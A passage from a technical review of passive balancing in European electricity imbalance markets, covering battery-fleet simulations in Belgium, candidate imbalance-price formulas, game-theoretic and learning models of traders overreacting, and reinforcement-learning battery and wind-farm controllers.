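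More encouragingly, once the fleet reached 100 MW, the cautious owners earned more than the middle group. Bruninx and colleagues suggest that stricter thresholds kept the cautious owners from acting in the quarter-hours when an overshoot was most likely. Owners may therefore have a commercial reason to become more selective, but if they all chose the same stricter thresholds, they would all act at the same few moments.

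### Three price formulas

The researchers repeated the test with two formulas that Elia is considering as replacements for the current one. Under the current formula, in force since November 2024, an average imbalance of less than 25 MW in either direction produces a neutral price, halfway between the cheapest upward and downward bids. Outside that band, the price is either the average price of automatic reserve or the price of the most expensive manual reserve in use, whichever is more extreme. The price can therefore jump when the imbalance changes by one megawatt.

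One candidate replaces the jump with a smooth curve, but this makes little difference to an on/off battery. Suppose the neutral price is €80 per MWh, the reserve price is €200, and a battery discharges above €150. Under the current formula, the battery switches on when the shortage passes 25 MW. With the curve used in the simulation, it switches on at about 24 MW. Bruninx and colleagues had adjusted Elia's example curve to stay close to the edges of the existing band, so a gentler curve might do better. However, in the assessment in Elia's *“Real-time price” design note II* (2025), which included a trial with self-learning trading programs, the smoothed formula scored poorly at discouraging swings.

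The other candidate weights the two reserve prices by volume. If Elia uses 90 MW of automatic reserve at €150 and 10 MW of manual reserve at €400, the current formula gives €400 and the weighted one gives €175. Fewer batteries respond to this less extreme price. With a small fleet, the missing response would have been useful, and the other two formulas gave lower costs. From 300 MW upwards, the weighted formula gave the lowest costs. Its running price was typically a slightly less accurate guide to the final price, but it was very far off less often.

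Part of this advantage may not last, because the batteries kept thresholds fitted to the more extreme prices of 2022. Owners who faced milder prices for a year would probably lower their thresholds. In any case, costs first fell and then rose under all three formulas. The results support the researchers' conclusion that reducing the swings within the quarter-hour matters more than the choice of formula.

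### How the simplifications affect the result

The simulated batteries operate as if they had no effect on the price. A company with 100 MW would soon notice its effect and hold back, so the simulation probably exaggerates the harm from a few large fleets. The assumption is nearly accurate for many small owners, because other owners' responses cause most of the price movement against them. The simulation also exaggerates herding by giving the whole middle group the same pair of price thresholds. This makes 60% of the capacity switch at the same prices, whereas real owners would differ more.

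The imbalances recorded in 2023 already include the responses of greenhouses and other plants that were following the price. The simulated 200 MW is therefore added to an existing fleet of unknown size. Those older participants behave in the simulation exactly as they did in 2023, but in reality some of them would respond less once batteries had taken the best prices, so more batteries could be added before costs began to rise.

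Other simplifications make the fleet look safer than it is. In the model, reserve follows the imbalance instantly. Real automatic reserve has up to five minutes to reach full power, and manual reserve has 12.5 minutes, according to Claeys (2026), *Welke waarde heeft flexibiliteit vanuit het standpunt van de hoogspanningsnetbeheerder?*, an Elia presentation. Late reserve can enlarge a swing, as TenneT found in the Netherlands. Elia also orders most of its manual reserve before the quarter-hour starts, based on a forecast. If batteries then remove the shortage that Elia expected, the reserve arrives anyway and creates a surplus. The model leaves out this error because it calls manual reserve only when needed.

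Fitting the thresholds to 2022 prices is questionable. Elia excluded that year from its own price analysis because of the energy crisis. Prices in 2023 were probably low enough to trigger charging but too low to trigger discharging, so a battery with these thresholds would spend much of its time full and idle. If so, each simulated megawatt did less than a well-tuned one would, and the estimates of both the best fleet size and the size at which the fleet becomes harmful are too high.

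The effect of sharing reserve across borders is harder to judge. Elia joined the European platform for automatic reserve in November 2024. It joined the platform for manual reserve in May 2025, according to ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European system operators. Cheap foreign reserve makes an overshoot less expensive to correct, but it also makes a battery's help less valuable. Both effects should flatten the cost curve. A new problem is that the Belgian price can now reflect a shortage in Germany, so Belgian batteries may respond when Belgium itself is balanced.

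Using fixed rules could also have skewed the results in either direction. A controller that predicted the other batteries' responses could stop before the fleet overshot. It could just as well learn to exploit the mismatch between the minutes in which the price is set and the full quarter-hour over which it is settled, a weakness that *Gaming Strategies in European Imbalance Settlement Mechanisms* (2025) demonstrates. In one such tactic, described by Elia, a fast battery worsens the imbalance early in the quarter-hour, which raises the price, and then reverses to collect it. Researchers have trained reinforcement-learning traders for the Belgian market, but this simulation did not include any.

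Some of the simulation's errors make its estimates too high and others make them too low, so 200 and 450 MW are rough figures for one country in one year. The general pattern is more reliable because it follows from delay, on/off responses and quarter-hour settlement, all of which exist in the real market.

### What Elia has proposed

Elia's analysis of 2023 found that the price did not match the average state of the system in 8% of quarter-hours. A common cause was a brief surplus in a quarter-hour that was otherwise close to balance. Downward reserve becomes expensive quickly, so a surplus of a few minutes could make the price very negative for the whole quarter-hour.

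A better formula would correct some of these prices, but Elia points out that it can't remove the swings by itself. If a quarter-hour starts with a shortage and ends with an equal surplus, the running price gives companies a strong incentive to add power at the start. That incentive then gradually fades, although the average imbalance never needed correcting. Companies would know to do nothing only if they had a good forecast of the final price.

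Elia tested such a forecast from September to November 2024, publishing it two minutes before each quarter-hour with an indication of how certain it was. Companies that trust a forecast have less reason to chase the running price, which would weaken the feedback within the quarter-hour. But they would all still be acting on the same forecast. If Elia forecasts a shortage of 100 MW and 300 MW of batteries respond, their response makes the forecast wrong. To avoid this, Elia also has to predict the response. It plans a tool that takes expected responses into account when calculating how much reserve to activate.

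In April 2025, Elia declined to choose between the two candidates for the new formula because neither met all its aims, and said it would make a proposal in 2026. The contract changes in Elia's *Public consultation on the Proposal for Amendments to the Terms & Conditions* (2025), published that September, dealt with flexible grid connections and faster settlement instead.

The ramp limits that Elia is considering for batteries would act directly on the swings, and ENTSO-E (2025) has recommended such limits for storage across Europe. Bruninx and colleagues also suggest prescribing the shape of a battery's response, or charging owners who contribute to large overshoots. Any of these rules would face the enforcement problem that caused the Dutch proposal to fail.

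Elia would prefer large batteries to leave passive balancing and sell automatic reserve, where it controls their output every few seconds. It therefore wants reserve to earn them more than following the price does. This shift would remove the largest and fastest devices from the loop. But Elia expects many smaller batteries to remain outside the reserve market and warns that they could cause the same swings if they closely follow an inaccurate price.

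Ending passive balancing isn't realistic. In *Summer outlook 2026* (2026), Elia counts on companies' responses to the price, alongside paid reserve, to absorb surplus solar power on sunny weekends when Belgium can't export it all. Claeys expects the flexibility needed for balancing to grow by more than 50% over the next decade, which should allow a larger fleet to respond without overshooting, but the fleet may grow faster than that need. Requests to connect to Elia's grid rose from 45 in 2020 to 280 in 2025. Batteries and data centres account for much of the increase, although Elia calls the pipeline of large battery projects uncertain.

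## Two traders who learn when to react

The simulated batteries in Belgium kept the same price thresholds however often they overshot. Real companies can learn from their losses, so the overshoots might fade with experience. Lips and Lens tested this idea with a game in which two companies face a series of shortages and each decides whether to respond. In the main set of simulations, the companies still overreacted to about 14 to 26% of shortages, on average, after they had finished learning. Lips and Lens, who call passive balancing "smart balancing", conclude that the danger is "inherent to smart balancing and not a question of implementation", but their results support a narrower claim.

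### The game

A 200 MW power station fails at the start of a quarter-hour, and two balancing parties can each respond with 150 MW. Reserve has to cover 200 MW if neither responds and 50 MW if one does. If both respond, their 300 MW turns the shortage into a surplus of 100 MW.

Lips and Lens ran these cases through a model of the German system with no cross-border power exchange, and added up each party's earnings over two quarter-hours. A party gains g if it acts alone, and each party loses l if both act. In the table, Party 1's payoff comes first.

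| | Party 2 waits | Party 2 acts |
|---|---|---|
| Party 1 waits | 0, 0 | 0, g |
| Party 1 acts | g, 0 | −l, −l |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither party can gain by changing only its own strategy. In two of the equilibria here, one party acts and the other waits. The active party would lose g by stopping, and the waiting party would lose l by acting. Each would rather be the active one, but the game doesn't determine which of them will be.

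In the remaining equilibrium, both parties choose at random. If Party 2 acts with probability p, Party 1 earns on average

(1 − p)·g − p·l

by acting, and nothing by waiting. Party 1 has no reason to prefer either choice when the two are equal, which gives p = g/(g + l). The same holds for Party 2.

The highest value of g/(g + l) in the study is 0.71, for slow equipment and a decision ten minutes after the failure. Each party then acts with probability 0.71, so both act in 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 50% of cases, exactly one acts in 41%, and neither acts in 8%. On average they earn nothing, because acting earns no more than waiting, which earns nothing. Bruninx and colleagues suggest that system operators encourage companies to allow for one another's reactions, but the two parties in this equilibrium already do so perfectly and still overreact in half of cases.

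An overreaction in this game leaves a surplus of 100 MW, half the size of the original shortage. Averaged over all the outcomes in the 0.71 case, the imbalance is about 88 MW, compared with 200 MW if neither party ever responded and 50 MW if exactly one always did. The danger comes from the sudden reversal and from what the parties do next. If both see the surplus and withdraw, the shortage returns and an oscillation can begin, but the game stops before that second decision.

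### How the parties learn

Lips and Lens use a rule called experience-weighted attraction. Each party keeps one score, called an attraction, for acting and another for waiting. After playing, it updates both scores with the payoffs it received or could have received, then favours the choice with the higher score. In *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games*, Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017) report that the rule fits experiments with people better than most other learning models.

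For each choice j, the update in round k is

N(k) = (1 − κ)(1 − α)·N(k−1) + 1

A_j(k) = [(1 − α)·N(k−1)·A_j(k−1) + w_j·π_j(k)] / N(k)

Here A_j is the attraction, π_j is the payoff that choice j earned or would have earned, and N measures accumulated experience. The weight w_j is 1 for the choice the party made and δ for the other. If δ = 0, a party learns only from the payoffs it received, which is a simple form of reinforcement learning. The memory loss α is the share of past experience that fades in each round. The attraction is an average of payoffs if κ = 0 and a running total if κ = 1.

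The party then acts with probability

p = exp(β·A_act) / [exp(β·A_act) + exp(β·A_wait)]

where β sets how closely it follows the scores. With β = 0 it tosses a coin, and with β = ∞ it always takes the choice with the higher score.

Suppose a party starts with a 50% probability of acting, with g = 0.27, l = 0.11, δ = 0.25, κ = 1 and β = 1. If it acts alone, its attraction to acting becomes 0.27 and that probability rises to 57%. If both parties act, it falls to 47%. A collision changes the probability less than a success does because the loss is smaller than the gain.

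Over many rounds, the parties can settle into different roles. In one of Lips and Lens's examples, with fast equipment, Dutch pricing and α = 0.05, one party ends up acting almost every time and the other very rarely. They then overreact to fewer than 5% of shortages, compared with more than 10% during part of the learning period. With the payoffs from the previous paragraph and the same memory loss, the rule settles with one party acting about 96% of the time and the other still acting about 29%. Both act in 28% of cases, because the second party risks little by acting.

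### The learned rates of overreaction

For the main results, Lips and Lens tried 27 combinations of δ, α and κ, each from 100 random starting points. They varied how long after the failure the parties decide and how fast their equipment can change its output. A plant that can change its output by 400% of capacity per minute reaches full power in 15 seconds, while one limited to 20% needs five minutes. The imbalance price follows the average reserve used in the quarter-hour under German pricing and the peak under Dutch pricing.

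Gains and losses in the table are scaled so that the largest gain and the largest loss add up to 1. The last column shows the average share of shortages that both parties respond to after learning with β = 1.

| Pricing | Decision after | Ramp per minute | g | l | g/(g + l) | Learned overreaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1 minute | 400% | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 15.6% |
| German | 1 minute | 20% | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 17.5% |
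| German | 5 minutes | 400% | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 22.1% |
| German | 5 minutes | 20% | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 23.9% |
| German | 10 minutes | 400% | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 24.9% |
| German | 10 minutes | 20% | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 25.5% |
| Dutch | 1 minute | 400% | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 14.3% |
| Dutch | 1 minute | 20% | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 15.4% |
| Dutch | 5 minutes | 400% | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 16.4% |
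| Dutch | 5 minutes | 20% | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 17.6% |
| Dutch | 10 minutes | 400% | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 19.2% |
| Dutch | 10 minutes | 20% | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 23.1% |

Traders who decide late collide more often because a late collision costs them less. By the tenth minute, the quarter-hour has been short for so long that it usually stays short on average even if both traders act. Under German pricing, both then receive a good price for the first quarter-hour and lose money only in the next. Dutch pricing is harsher because a reversal within the quarter-hour triggers the two prices of regulation state 2. The collision rate is lower under Dutch pricing in every matching case.

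Lips and Lens base their criticism of TenneT's longer publication delay on this pattern. For fast equipment, however, moving the decision from one minute to five raises the rate only from 14.3% to 16.4% under the pricing TenneT uses. The parties in the game also know g and l exactly, so the model can't be used to test whether uncertainty would deter them, as TenneT expected.

### Why slower ramps can encourage more parties to act

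If both parties ramp up over five minutes, their combined output takes more than three minutes to pass 200 MW. The surplus arrives later and each party sells less energy into it, so the loss from a collision falls. With German pricing and a decision after one minute, l drops from 0.44 to 0.35. The gain from acting alone rises slightly, from 0.28 to 0.31, because the slower response leaves more reserve in use for longer and keeps the price higher.

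Acting is therefore more attractive, and its probability in the random equilibrium rises from 0.38 to 0.47. The learned rate of overreaction rises much less, from 15.6% to 17.5%, while a ramp limit makes every collision more gradual. Lips and Lens accept that the limit is good for stability overall, and their figures provide no strong evidence against the Dutch proposal of 20% per minute.

### Is the risk inherent?

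The evidence for an inherent risk comes mostly from simulations with β = 1. When Lips and Lens repeated them with β = ∞, so that each party always took the choice with the higher score, average overreaction fell to between 0.1 and 0.5%. In nearly all the pairs, one party had settled into being active and the other into waiting. The few exceptions arose when a party settled on one choice early without trying the alternative.

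Two parties that tossed coins would collide 25% of the time, and several of the learned rates are close to that. As Pangallo and colleagues explain, this kind of learning ends near random play, possibly far from any Nash equilibrium, when payoffs are small or choices are noisy. In a third of the settings Lips and Lens tried, κ is 0, so the attraction to acting is an average payoff and must end up between −0.55 and 0.45. With β = 1, a party with an attraction in that range acts between 37 and 61% of the time, however long it learns. Doubling every payoff would have the same effect as doubling β, so the result depends on the scale of the payoffs as well as on the market.

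Some randomness is realistic, because companies misjudge prices and a learning program may try unprofitable actions to learn from them. Lips and Lens also point out that any change in the pricing rules or the published data, or a new competitor, can restart the learning and temporarily raise the rate of overreaction. In a market that keeps gaining batteries, the learning might never finish. But the size of the risk depends on how random the companies' decisions are, which Lips and Lens did not measure in any real company.

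### Many players

Economists have studied the same kind of game with more players, in which each decides whether to enter a market that pays well only if few others enter. Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, prove for two common kinds of learning that players eventually sort themselves into some who nearly always enter and others who nearly always stay out. This sorting would help the grid if it happened fast enough. *On a PDE model for Learning in Stochastic Market Entry Games* (2026) describes a typical pattern in which the total number of entrants soon approaches the market's capacity, but the sorting takes much longer.

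Even without sorting, many small parties do less harm than two large ones if they decide independently. If thirty 10 MW parties replace the two 150 MW ones, and acting is profitable until 20 of them have joined in, each acts with probability 19/29, or about 66%, in the random equilibrium. They overshoot a little more than a third of the time, but their total response typically differs from its average by only about 26 MW, compared with 96 MW for the two large parties in the 0.71 case.

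Independence is a strong assumption for programs that read the same data. In *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2021) study a large population whose members all follow the same learning rule and learn from the same results. Each player chooses between two roads that become slower as more people use them. At any fixed learning speed, a large enough population makes the learning unstable. The players' choices may then swing between two states or, if the roads differ, become chaotic.

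The same mathematics applies to acting and waiting if the profit from acting falls steadily as more parties act. Suppose the market balances when two-thirds of the parties act, and 60% act in the first round. If the population size multiplied by the learning speed is 6, the share moves to 69%, 66% and then 67%. If the product is 12, it moves to 77%, 49%, 89% and then 36%. The limit in this example is 9, above which the share keeps swinging, though its average still approaches two-thirds. The product plays the same role as the loop gain, except that here the learning itself causes the swings.

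The two parties in Lips and Lens avoid such cycles because they can take different roles, which Bielawski's players cannot do because they all share one strategy. Companies that each train their own software are more like the two parties, while a hundred batteries running copies of one program are more like Bielawski's players.

Each company also earns less as more companies join. *Modeling Stochastic Multi-Agent Interaction in Intraday Battery Energy Storage Dispatch* (2026) finds that prices flatten and profits disappear as the number of battery operators grows, although it models a different market, in which operators allow for their own effect on the price. Low profits should eventually drive some companies out. Until they leave, lower stakes could make collisions more frequent, because overreaction in Lips and Lens's simulations was most common when gains and losses were small.

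### Different assets and better information

Real companies differ, which makes it easier to settle who acts. Under the theory of equilibrium selection, the company with more to gain relative to what it could lose is the one that acts. Lips and Lens acknowledge that unequal games often end this way, without any overreaction. But each company has to know the other's payoffs, and these change. The owner of a full battery can gain a lot from a shortage, but an hour later the battery may be empty.

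The two parties could solve the game completely if they could communicate and take turns, for example by acting in alternate quarter-hours. Each would then earn g/2 on average instead of nothing. Lips and Lens recommend a communication channel for this purpose. The channel would need careful supervision, because competitors could also use it to agree to hold back and keep the price high.

The operator could instead publish a forecast of others' responses, but this helps only if it distinguishes between the parties, for instance by naming whose turn it is to respond. If the operator announces only that it expects a response of 150 MW, each party may assume that the other will provide it, so both may wait. If it announces only that 150 MW is still needed, both may act.

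Duffy and Hopkins's experiments suggest the same. They had groups of six students play the entry game for 100 rounds, with payoffs that made it profitable for exactly two to enter. Students who saw only their own payoffs began to divide into regular entrants and non-entrants towards the end. Telling them the payoff rule and the total number of entrants each round did not speed this up. When students could also see each other's choices, two of the three groups reached a stable division into two entrants and four non-entrants, one for the last 46 rounds and the other for the last 15. The third kept to this division for only seven rounds. System operators publish totals, which is the kind of information that made little difference in these experiments.

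Nine groups of students are weak evidence about trading software. Their game was also easier than trading on a grid because it never changed, whereas the number of profitable places on a grid changes with every disturbance. Duffy and Hopkins note that coordination becomes extremely challenging if that number keeps changing.

### Simulations with varying imbalances

Two studies replace the single repeated failure with historical German imbalances. *Agent-Based Analysis of the Impact of Near Real-Time Data and Smart Balancing* (2025) simulates many companies responding to published data. Passive balancing significantly reduced the amount and cost of reserve but made the frequency more variable. The harm was greater when the operator published the imbalance late and only in broad ranges.

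Schrade, Georgieva and Lens (2025), in *Frequency stability analysis of Smart Balancing scenarios in Germany*, modelled the whole continental grid with data from three periods in 2019 and reached a different conclusion about those ranges. In their simulations, publishing exact figures led to large, sudden responses, while publishing ranges led to smaller, steadier ones that avoided steep changes in frequency. The two studies may disagree because they assume different company behaviour, which Schrade and colleagues say affects their results. Both studies find that the effect on frequency depends on how the operator publishes its data.

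## Reinforcement-learning agents trained separately for one market

The two traders in Lips and Lens's game react to each other from the first round, but researchers usually train reinforcement-learning controllers for real imbalance markets one at a time. They use a simulator that replays past months, in which every other company does exactly what it did at the time. If several companies train controllers this way, the controllers first interact on the live grid.

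### What a controller can't learn alone

Suppose a country is 240 MW short and the imbalance price is €200 per MWh. Each megawatt cut from the shortage lowers the price by €0.50, so the price is €80 when the system is balanced. Three companies each own a 150 MW battery, and recharging costs them €80 per MWh.

A developer may train the controller as a price-taker, in a simulator that keeps the historical price whatever the controller does. This controller learns that every megawatt-hour it discharges earns €120 after the cost of recharging, so it discharges at full power. A more careful developer includes the battery's own effect on the price. Discharging q MW then earns q × (120 − 0.5q) euros per hour, which is highest at 120 MW. But each of the three companies gets this answer from a simulator that leaves out the other two.

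| How the companies train | Each battery (MW) | Total (MW) | Imbalance left | Price (€/MWh) | Profit per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, as price-takers | 150 | 450 | surplus of 210 MW | −25 | −€105 |
| Alone, with their own price effect | 120 | 360 | surplus of 120 MW | 20 | −€60 |
| Together, until none can gain by changing | 60 | 180 | shortage of 60 MW | 110 | €30 |

The careful developers still cause an overreaction. Each expected to earn €60 per MWh and loses €60 instead.

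Retraining on the new data does not necessarily help. Each company now sees the other two discharging a combined 240 MW, which removes the whole shortage, so its best response is to stay idle. All three stay idle, the shortage returns, and after the next retraining they each discharge 120 MW again. With two companies the same procedure would settle at 80 MW each, but with three it alternates forever. The swing would take weeks or months rather than minutes, depending on how often the companies retrain. It disappears if they learn from the average of all their past data instead of only the latest. Each battery then discharges 120 MW in the first round, nothing in the second, and 60 MW from the third onwards.

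### Learning while the others learn

Training all the controllers in one simulator would expose them to each other's behavior earlier, but each one's learning would then disrupt the others'. A reinforcement-learning controller estimates from experience how much each action earns. The estimate is useful only if the same action in the same situation keeps earning about the same amount. When other controllers are learning too, their strategies change, and so do the earnings from each action, a problem researchers call non-stationarity. A controller that observes only its own results can't distinguish a competitor's new strategy from a change in demand.

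In *Non-stationarity in multiagent reinforcement learning in electricity market simulation*, Renshaw-Whitman, Zobernig and colleagues (2024) used a small simulated electricity market to measure the gap between each seller's predicted and actual profit, and how much more the seller could have earned by responding as well as possible to the others' current bids. With one learning seller, both figures fell close to zero. With three independent learners whose costs and capacities were fixed, the predictions also became accurate, but the sellers still earned less than they could have. Anyone who checked only the predictions would have thought training was finished.

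The study then compared two algorithms that differ only in how each seller estimates its profit during training. The first uses only the seller's own bid. The second uses everyone's bids, although each seller still bids on its own after training. When two sellers competed on price, the second algorithm came much closer to the correct equilibrium. When they chose quantities as well as prices, sellers trained with the first algorithm earned more, so a regulator relying on it would overestimate how much companies could profit from strategic bidding.

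These markets had at most five sellers and no batteries, and each experiment was repeated only three times. Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, estimates that use everyone's actions become correct. Correct estimates do not necessarily prevent collisions, since the traders in Lips and Lens's game know their payoffs exactly and still collide. Central training would also require competing companies to reveal their bids, and often their costs and battery levels.

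### Controllers for the Belgian and Dutch markets

Most recent work on the Belgian market trains a single controller against recorded data. *Model Predictive Control-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Implicit Balancing* (Karimi Madahi, Bruninx and colleagues, 2025) gives a battery controller an optimiser's suggestions, which it need not follow. *System-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Implicit Imbalance Participation in Belgium* (Pavirani, Karimi Madahi and colleagues, 2025) uses the state of the whole grid as an input to a battery's controller. *Multi-market value-stacking* (Hendrickx, Pavirani and Develder, 2026) combines passive balancing with the first layer of balancing reserve. *Every minute counts* (Bruninx, Karimi Madahi and colleagues, 2026) covers the largest plant, a real offshore wind farm called Norther, and simulates a controller that reduces its output when the price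 is negative.

| Plant | What the controller observes | Data | Own effect on price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery, 1 to 100 MW (Karimi Madahi and colleagues) | Time, battery level, its average power so far in the quarter-hour, the running price for each possible action, the optimiser's advice | Belgium, 2023 | Yes |
| Battery, 1 MW (Pavirani and colleagues) | Live grid data in addition to the usual inputs | Belgium, three years | No |
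| Battery, 10 MW (Hendrickx and colleagues) | Time, running price, battery level, wear, reserve commitments | Belgium, 2022 | No |
| Wind farm, 370 MW (Bruninx and colleagues) | Available wind power, schedule, deviation so far, running price, prices of reserve, forecast of the imbalance | Belgium, 2022 and 2023 | Yes |

The agents' reward is mostly money. The first battery in the table earns its power multiplied by the final imbalance price, and the wind farm receives the corresponding sum at the end of each quarter-hour. Hendrickx and colleagues subtract penalties for wearing out the battery and for leaving too little energy to deliver the promised reserve. None of these three rewards penalizes enlarging the national imbalance, so the controllers avoid enlarging it only when that costs them money.

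The agents' training data overlap heavily. Karimi Madahi et al. and Hendrickx et al. both use the first 20 days of each month for training, the next five for choosing the best version, and the rest for testing. Competing companies would have much the same public data from Elia to learn from.

Learned controllers commonly ignore their own effect on the price. Nine of the thirteen in an overview that Bruninx and colleagues compiled for the wind farm study do so, including their own group's earlier work on batteries and all three controllers for car charging. The largest car-charging controller manages 330 kW, far too little to move a national price, so the assumption that it has no effect is accurate when it acts alone. The assumption is no longer accurate when a thousand similar controllers charge 330 MW of cars.

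The overview also includes a controller for a 1 MW battery on the Dutch market, which ignores its own effect on prices too. Its developers tested it on data from 2024, the year of the oscillations. The controller could learn to handle the two prices of regulation state 2, and a more cautious version stayed closer to its schedule when they applied. But because the test used recorded data, the controller's response could not make the oscillations worse.

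Giving controllers more live data also has both benefits and risks. Pavirani and colleagues found that grid data improved their controller's decisions, particularly in quarter-hours when a late change in the national imbalance strongly affects the price. One battery can use this data to avoid a costly mistake. But if a whole fleet learned to respond to the same late change, it would act when the operator has the least time to correct an overshoot.

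### What changes when a controller knows its effect on the price

In a ten-day test by Karimi Madahi and colleagues, reinforcement learning without the optimiser's guidance earned €5.98 per megawatt per quarter-hour with a 1 MW battery and €3.28 with a 50 MW battery. The larger battery earned less per megawatt because it reduces the imbalance, which lowers the price it receives. Adding the optimiser's guidance raised profit by 16% for the small battery and by 5% for the large one. The second gain was smaller because the optimiser's simplified market model does not accurately capture the effect of a large battery.

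The 100 MW controller earned more than an optimiser that was given the imbalance for the next ten hours, partly because the optimiser left out some of Elia's manual reserve. The learned controller could also change its power every minute, while the optimiser was limited to one setting per quarter-hour. When the researchers replaced the minute-by-minute changes with their average, the optimiser earned more, provided it was given the imbalance for at least the next hour.

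Some profitable changes within the quarter-hour work against the grid. In *Gaming Strategies in European Imbalance Settlement Mechanisms*, Karimi Madahi, Bruninx and colleagues (2025) calculated the best plan for a 10 MW battery with perfect knowledge of the quarter-hour. In the plan for one evening in March 2023, when Belgium had a small surplus, the battery helped the grid by charging in every minute but one. In the seventh minute, when Elia was already using the most downward reserve, the battery discharged at full power. This forced Elia to accept more extreme bids and moved the price for the whole quarter-hour from −€85 to −€351 per MWh, so the battery was paid much more for its charging. The plan came from an optimiser, and the researchers did not report how often their learned controller used such tactics.

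The wind farm results are more encouraging. Without control, forecast errors cost the farm €3.22 per megawatt in each quarter-hour. A rule with fixed price thresholds reduced this to €1.47, and the learned controller turned it into a gain of €0.12. However, the learned controller sometimes cut so much output that a negative price became positive, so the farm had to pay for the energy it had withheld.

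Bruninx and colleagues therefore continued the training with a different goal, the average result in the worst 5% or the worst 1% of cases. The number of overshoots fell by 16% and 27% respectively, while savings remained about the same. This suggests that a company can make its controller safer for the grid at almost no cost to itself. However, the controller learned to be cautious only about its own 370 MW. Its training did not include a second wind farm responding to the same negative price, so it did not learn how much output the two would withdraw together.

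### Many learners in one simulation

*PowerMarketJax* (2026), a set of simulated electricity markets for testing learning programs, includes a local market where 1,200 households, each with solar panels and a battery, trade every 15 minutes. Reinforcement learning reduced the average household's daily cost from €1.20 to between €0.69 and €0.77.

One strategy the agents learned was to charge from the midday solar surplus and discharge in the evening. A household that did this alone gained about €1.13 per day. As more households adopted the strategy, the midday price rose and the evening price fell. The gain turned negative when about 210 to 240 households, roughly a fifth of the market, were using it.

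Some households learned the strategy when each trained its own neural network, but none did when they all shared one. Only a minority can profit from the strategy, and households that share one network have difficulty taking different roles, like the players in Bielawski and colleagues' model. The shared network still produced the highest average profit, even without this kind of trading.

In *A Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Home Energy Management Systems*, Qin, Wang and Wu test the price effect more directly, although on a single customer. They train three programs: one for appliances that can run at another time, one for heating and cooling, and one for devices that can be switched off. One version trains with a fixed daily price curve, and the other trains with a retailer that changes its prices after each response to increase its revenue.

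| Price curve in the test | Cost after fixed-price training | Cost after responsive-price training |
|---|---|---|
| The original curve | $14.71 | $14.72 |
| The curve the retailer finally reached | $17.77 | $15.53 |
| A random curve | $17.93 | $15.52 |

Qin and colleagues conclude that training with responsive prices produces programs that cope better with new prices. The figures support that, but they don't show that the programs learned how their own consumption affects the price. The advantage was just as large on the random price curve, which did not respond to anyone's consumption. The fixed-price version was trained on only one curve, so training it on a varied set of historical curves might have helped as much.

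*Harnessing Implicit Cooperation* (Salazar-Peña, Tabares and González-Mancera, 2026) reports the best result for separate training. The paper compares three ways of training the agents in a local electricity market, each with three learning algorithms, on a standard test network with 34 connection points. In the first, a central program trained and controlled everything. In the second, training was central but each agent acted alone. In the third, each agent trained and acted alone. The best version of the third achieved 91.7% of the central program's coordination score, and its balance between supply and demand varied 31% less than under the second.

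These agents had help that competing companies do not get. They observed system-wide measures such as congestion, and their rewards included the same measures, so an agent that increased congestion lost reward even if it made money. The agents also trained together in one simulation, so each could adapt to the others before the test. The experiment is good evidence that agents can coordinate without exchanging messages when their rewards reflect the state of the grid, but a profit-seeking battery owner has a different reward.

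One of the three algorithms, soft actor-critic, became unstable when the agents trained alone. It gives agents an extra reward for keeping their choices partly random so that they continue to explore, and Salazar-Peña and colleagues blame this randomness for the instability. Soft actor-critic is also the most common algorithm among the learned controllers that Bruninx and colleagues reviewed. Those controllers learned alone on recorded data, where the problem can't arise, but it might if companies let them continue learning on the live market.

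### Price-takers that settle down

Ignoring one's own effect on the price does not always cause problems. *Decentralized Integration of Grid Edge Resources into Wholesale Electricity Markets* (Feng and Liu, 2025) uses a mean-field game to model many small owners of solar panels and batteries who treat the price as given. In a mean-field game, each participant responds to the combined behaviour of a very large population instead of to individual competitors. In equilibrium, the prices that owners expect lead them to charge and discharge in a way that produces those same prices.

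Each owner keeps an estimate of the price for every hour of the day and plans the battery's use accordingly. After the market sets the actual price, the owner corrects the estimate by

change = δ × (actual price − estimate) / √(number of days)

where δ is a learning speed between 0 and 1. Suppose δ is 0.5, the estimate is €100 and the actual price is €60. On the first day the estimate falls by €20, to €80. On the hundredth day the same error lowers it by only €2. The corrections become smaller with time, so the owners do not all abandon an hour because it was expensive once. In the three-battery example, learning from the average of all past data had the same calming effect.

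In Feng and Liu's simulations, the market settled into a steady daily pattern with lower peaks and less volatile prices, even after sudden changes in supply or demand. They prove that an equilibrium exists, and that in a large enough population an owner could gain very little by departing from the equilibrium strategy. They have not proved that the learning always reaches the equilibrium.

These owners keep learning from prices that include the effect of the whole population, whereas the controllers on the Belgian market are trained on recordings that don't include it. The owners also submit their planned consumption an hour ahead, and the operator schedules power stations to match the total. If many owners shift their consumption together, the price therefore changes before they can unbalance the grid. In passive balancing, the operator learns of the response only when it happens. The proof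 also assumes that the price changes smoothly with demand, but the Belgian imbalance price can jump.

### The missing experiment

A limited search found no published test that ran controllers trained by different teams, or from different random seeds, together on one grid model. A random seed is the number that determines a program's initial settings and its random choices during training. Karimi Madahi and colleagues trained each version of their battery controller from five seeds, and Bruninx and colleagues did the same for the wind farm, but both groups tested every controller alone. Multi-agent studies usually have a different aim. *Strategic Arbitrage in Electricity Markets* (2026), for example, examines the equilibria among a few storage operators who can each move the price. Controllers that different companies trained separately may start far from any equilibrium.

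Most of the tools for such a test exist. Bruninx and colleagues built the minute-by-minute Belgian simulator for threshold-driven batteries, and the wind farm controller was trained in it. Several teams could train battery controllers on the same public data, some as price-takers and some accounting for their own effect on the price. The researchers would then stop all learning and run the controllers together on months of data not used in training, while increasing the total capacity from 50 to 1,000 MW. The simulator would also need a realistic delay in its reserve.

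At each size, the test should compare copies of one controller with controllers trained from different seeds and with controllers from different teams. It would mainly measure the cost of reserve, the imbalance in each minute, and how closely the controllers' actions match. The benchmark would be the threshold-driven batteries, which raised costs starting at about 450 MW.

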